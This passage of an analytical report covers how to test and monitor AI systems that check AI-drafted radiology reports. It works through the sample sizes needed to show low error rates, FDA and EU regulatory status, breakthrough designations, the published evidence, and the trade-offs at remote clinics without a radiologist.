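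Testing every finding separately may be impractical, because a draft can mention thousands of them, and each can vary in location, severity and change since the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, who heads the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that testing every one "would be infeasible". A good checker could also fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

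Both points are reasons to keep the list of floors short and to choose them by how much harm an error could do. A hospital might set one floor for each broad type of error (text-internal, unsupported finding, laterality, omission) and one for each of a few emergencies such as pneumothorax. It could pool the remaining findings and have radiologists read a sample for anything unexpected. Rare findings would get less protection than common ones, which no realistic test can avoid.

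### How many reports a test needs

Showing that a system has a very low failure rate takes thousands of reports. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 reports. A test of about 3,000 reports with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one report fails, the test needs about 4,700 reports to support the same conclusion. Similarly, to show that automatic correction introduces errors into fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct drafts, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 correct drafts and find no new errors.

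Measuring sensitivity takes even more drafts, because most contain no critical error. At a rate of 4.6%, collecting 300 critical errors requires about 6,500 drafts. With three readers per draft, as in the MAIRA-X study, that means almost 20,000 readings. If the checker found 270 of the 300 errors, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 86% and 93%. The MAIRA-X study covered 561 examinations, so at the same rate it would supply only about 26 critical errors for testing a checker.

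Measuring performance on each type of error takes many more drafts. If 5% of critical errors are laterality errors, the 6,500 drafts contain about 15 of them. A checker that found all 15 might still miss nearly one in five laterality errors in the long run. Collecting 300 laterality errors would take about 130,000 drafts.

Researchers can get a better estimate of sensitivity for the same work by oversampling examinations where errors are likely, as Sharma and colleagues did for lines and tubes. They then need a separate sample of ordinary examinations to estimate the prevalence of errors, and therefore the share of flags that are correct. Studies of better generators will need more drafts, with the 6,500 rising to 30,000 at a critical error rate of 1%.

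### Other hospitals, live trials and monitoring

Performance at one hospital is weak evidence about performance at another. RG-MVR's agreement with the original reports was far lower on Chinese X-rays than on American ones, and a checker that relies on reading images could have the same problem. The evaluation should include hospitals that use different scanners, have different reporting habits, and supplied no training data to either the generator or the checker. A hospital can also run the checker for some weeks and count its false alarms before showing any flags to radiologists.

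Only a prospective trial can measure how radiologists respond to the checker. In the simplest design, examinations are randomly assigned to drafts with or without the checker, and a panel judges the signed reports without knowing which group they came from. If both groups had a true critical error rate of 3.0%, the trial would need about 6,100 reports per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point. Ruling out an increase of half a point would take about 24,500 per group.

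Data from routine use cover far more reports, but they usually measure something other than errors. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) reports that Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays across eight million reports. Those gains do not show how many wrong drafts radiologists signed.

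Kottler also describes a practical way to monitor AI after its introduction. A language model extracts the findings from each signed report and compares them with the AI's output, and radiologists review a sample of the agreements and disagreements. Kottler acknowledges that the automatic comparison alone cannot give sensitivity or specificity. The most worrying errors would be among the agreements, because when a radiologist accepts a false statement from the AI, the signed report matches the AI's output. It is easy to review too few of these cases. To show that fewer than 0.1% of agreements conceal a critical error, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 and find no such errors.

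Small samples can also miss a gradual decline in performance. If the true rate of critical errors is 3%, a monthly review of 500 reports will usually find between 8 and 23. A rise to 4% would produce about 20, which is within that range.

A new version of either the generator or the checker should trigger a new test. Vendors may object that this delays improvements, and a hospital that waited a year to replace a poor generator with a much better one would harm patients. A short test on the fixed image set, followed by closer monitoring of the first few thousand reports, seems a reasonable compromise when a radiologist still reads every report. That compromise is harder to justify for automatic correction or unattended release, because nobody reads the report afterwards to catch errors the short test missed.

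### When US law treats a checker as a medical device

US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
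2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A checker that analyses images fails the first condition, so it is a device. RAD-LINTER splits the work between an image classifier and a language model that receives only the classifier's scores. This split would not obviously change the checker's status as a device, because the classifier still analyses the image.

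A text-only checker can pass, since the FDA guidance lists radiology reports as medical information. The closest example in the guidance is software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews and finalises. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it.

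None of the examples is a report checker, so where the boundary falls is partly a matter of interpretation. A text-only checker could still be regulated if it is used for time-critical decisions, because the FDA considers that professionals making them have too little time to review the software's reasoning and are more prone to automation bias. A checker that alerted emergency department staff to contradictory statements about a pneumothorax might therefore count as a device. Automatic rewriting is hard to reconcile with the third condition.

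A text checker could fall outside regulation when it proofreads a radiologist's report, but its status would be unclear when it proofreads a draft from an AI generator without FDA authorisation. Under the guidance, results from other devices generally count as medical information if those devices are used in line with their FDA-required labelling, and an unauthorised generator has no such labelling.

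The American College of Radiology reads the 2026 revision as confirming that software analysing images to make diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight. The position of hospitals that adapt a general vision-language model themselves is less settled. Mosaic has petitioned the FDA to clarify when such a model is a finished device and when it is only a component (AuntMinnie, *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*). Mosaic argues that a model designed and marketed for diagnosing from images is a device even if the buyer trains it further. The company has an interest in the answer because it is seeking FDA authorisation for its own drafting tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners launches new AI-based platform*.

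The guidance is non-binding and sets no maximum error rate. If a text-only checker falls outside regulation, no agency has to examine the vendor's sensitivity figures before a hospital buys it, so the hospital has to examine them itself.

### What the Breakthrough designations mean

The FDA gave three companies' drafting tools a Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026. Cognita's chest X-ray model received it in March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*), Aidoc's First Read in June, and Harrison.ai's drafting software in November.

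FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* is for devices that could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. It offers companies early discussions with the agency, the chance to agree on a trial plan in advance, and priority when they submit the product. The product must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. By the end of 2025 the agency had granted 1,246 breakthrough designations and authorised 185 of the devices for sale, about 15%. Some of the others were still in development.

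A designation can also cover only part of what a product does. Palmer reports that Aidoc's designation for First Read covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, but a draft chest X-ray report mentions many more.

Harrison.ai states that its software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the software's drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In the company's internal tests on 14 important findings, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This is encouraging evidence that the software and the radiologist miss partly different findings, although both missed the other 37%. The 63% figure does not show how many false findings the drafts contained or whether radiologists would have accepted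 the true ones.

Even full authorisation does not guarantee strong evidence. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, in research summarised by RAPS, examined therapeutic devices that had received both the designation and authorisation. About one in ten had reached the market without clinical testing, and one in seven had missed its main effectiveness goal. These rates may not apply to imaging software, since the devices studied were treatments.

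### What regulators had authorised by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no general tool for drafting chest X-ray or CT reports appears to have been authorised in the US. Palmer found none in June, although radiology practices were already using several such tools in ethics-approved research. First Read and Harrison.ai's software were both still investigational at the end of November.

Regulators have cleared narrower tools. A letter from the FDA (2026), dated 28 July, allows the company See-Mode to sell SMART-B, which locates a single suspicious lesion on two breast ultrasound views, describes it in standard terms and generates a report for a physician to check and approve. See-Mode's thyroid tool, which the company cites in its application, works in much the same way. The FDA cleared SMART-B as "substantially equivalent" to an existing breast ultrasound product, but that comparison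 does not establish an error rate for the finished reports.

South Korea's regulator went further and approved M4CXR, a generator of preliminary chest X-ray reports, in June, according to *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026). In Europe, a lumbar spine MRI tool that detects, describes and reports findings has the CE mark required for sale (Imaging Technology News, 2026). None of these authorisations is for a system that checks another system's drafts.

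The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by its intended purpose and does not draw the American line between text and images. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A spelling checker would probably not count as a medical device, but a text-only checker that warns that a report may have wrongly ruled out a pneumothorax could well be one. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and requires their makers to provide for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. Neither law sets a limit on errors in reports. Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026) notes that the European Commission has also proposed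 its own breakthrough designation to speed up access to the market.

Professional guidance is similarly general. The joint statement from five radiology societies advises buyers on how to evaluate AI tools, monitor their stability and safety, and decide whether to let them work autonomously. It covers imaging AI as a whole, so a hospital that wants a numerical limit for checked drafts will have to set its own.

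### The published evidence against the standard

| Requirement | Best evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of errors in unaltered AI drafts | RadFlag, on 208 MedVersa drafts: 28% of unsupported sentences found, 73% of flags right | A 2024 generator, with GPT-4 comparing drafts with reports, not images |
| Fewer critical errors in final reports | First Read: important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports, against 4.4% without it | Tests a generator, not a checker, and the two groups may have differed |
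| Net removal of at least 35% of critical errors | CheXPoT removed about 13 false mentions for each correct one it lost | No radiologist reviewed the results, and about half of the correct pneumothorax mentions disappeared |
| Floor for text-internal errors | Qwen3 at Kunming: 99% sensitivity in 95,582 reports | Radiologists wrote the reports |
| Floor for omissions | Aidoc in Stockholm: 17 of the first reader's 24 missed haemorrhages | One finding, in doctors' reports |
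| Floor for laterality errors | GPT-4o with rules: 16 of 18 mismatches with the order | No detection rate for errors that conflict only with the image |
| Enough critical errors in AI drafts | Sharma and colleagues: 561 examinations, equivalent to about 26 critical errors | Less than a tenth of the 300 needed, and no checker tested |
| Testing at other hospitals | Qwen3 at a second Kunming hospital: balanced accuracy of 0.94 | Text errors only, with the same two experts as judges |
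| Randomised trial | MASAI, with 105,934 women | The AI marked mammograms and wrote no reports |
| Monitoring in use | RadCLARE: recorded errors fell from 4.19% to 0.85% of reports | Mostly spelling mistakes, and no comparison hospital |
| Retesting after a model change | None among these studies | Everything |

On this evidence, a hospital could justify using a text checker as a silent audit or as a prompt just before signing, if the errors resemble those in the published tests. It could justify using an image-reading checker in a silent audit or a trial. There is a good case for using some single-finding detectors, such as Aidoc's for haemorrhage, as prompts. Automatic correction of anything that depends on the image and unattended release of general reports are both far from meeting the standard.

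### Is the bar too high where no radiologist is available?

Every calculation so far has compared AI with radiologists' reports, which some patients will not get. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients X-rayed at a remote clinic have an urgent finding. The clinic's only doctor, who is not a radiologist, would miss 25 of these findings, and an AI draft would miss 10. Even if the drafts failed every test above, they would alert the doctor to at least 15 urgent findings per 1,000 patients that the doctor would otherwise miss. Requiring experts to read 6,500 drafts before anyone may use them would then lead to deaths during the study.

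That argument is strong, but false alarms weaken it. If the AI also reported an urgent finding in 5% of the other 950 patients, about 48 people with nothing urgent could face a transfer or a needle in the chest. False alarms are mostly a nuisance if the doctor can repeat the X-ray or send it to a distant radiologist, but they could cancel out the benefit if the doctor acts on the text alone. The AI's error rates might also be much worse at the clinic than in the published tests, because the clinic's equipment and patients may differ greatly from those in the training data, and there may be no earlier scans for comparison.

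In wealthy countries, the argument is usually about delay. Imaging Technology News cites research showing that the time American outpatients wait for a report more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Petitioners described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* want an exemption from part of the FDA's review. They argue that the review is burdensome, suits fast-changing software badly, and leads companies to offer American hospitals narrower products than they sell elsewhere. But radiologists still read the delayed scans, and AI can shorten the wait for urgent cases by moving them to the front of the queue. That requires much less of the software than replacing the radiologist's reading.

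Not all companies want a low accuracy standard. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told Palmer that the accuracy needed to help radiologists is "very, very high", because a draft they do not trust saves them no time.

At a remote clinic with no radiologist, the AI should be compared with the care patients get now. A system that clearly improves on that care is worth using, even if its error rate would be unacceptable at a teaching hospital. But because nobody at the clinic can notice when the drafts are wrong, it has a greater need than a large hospital to test the system locally before use and to have an outside radiologist regularly read a sample of its X-rays.
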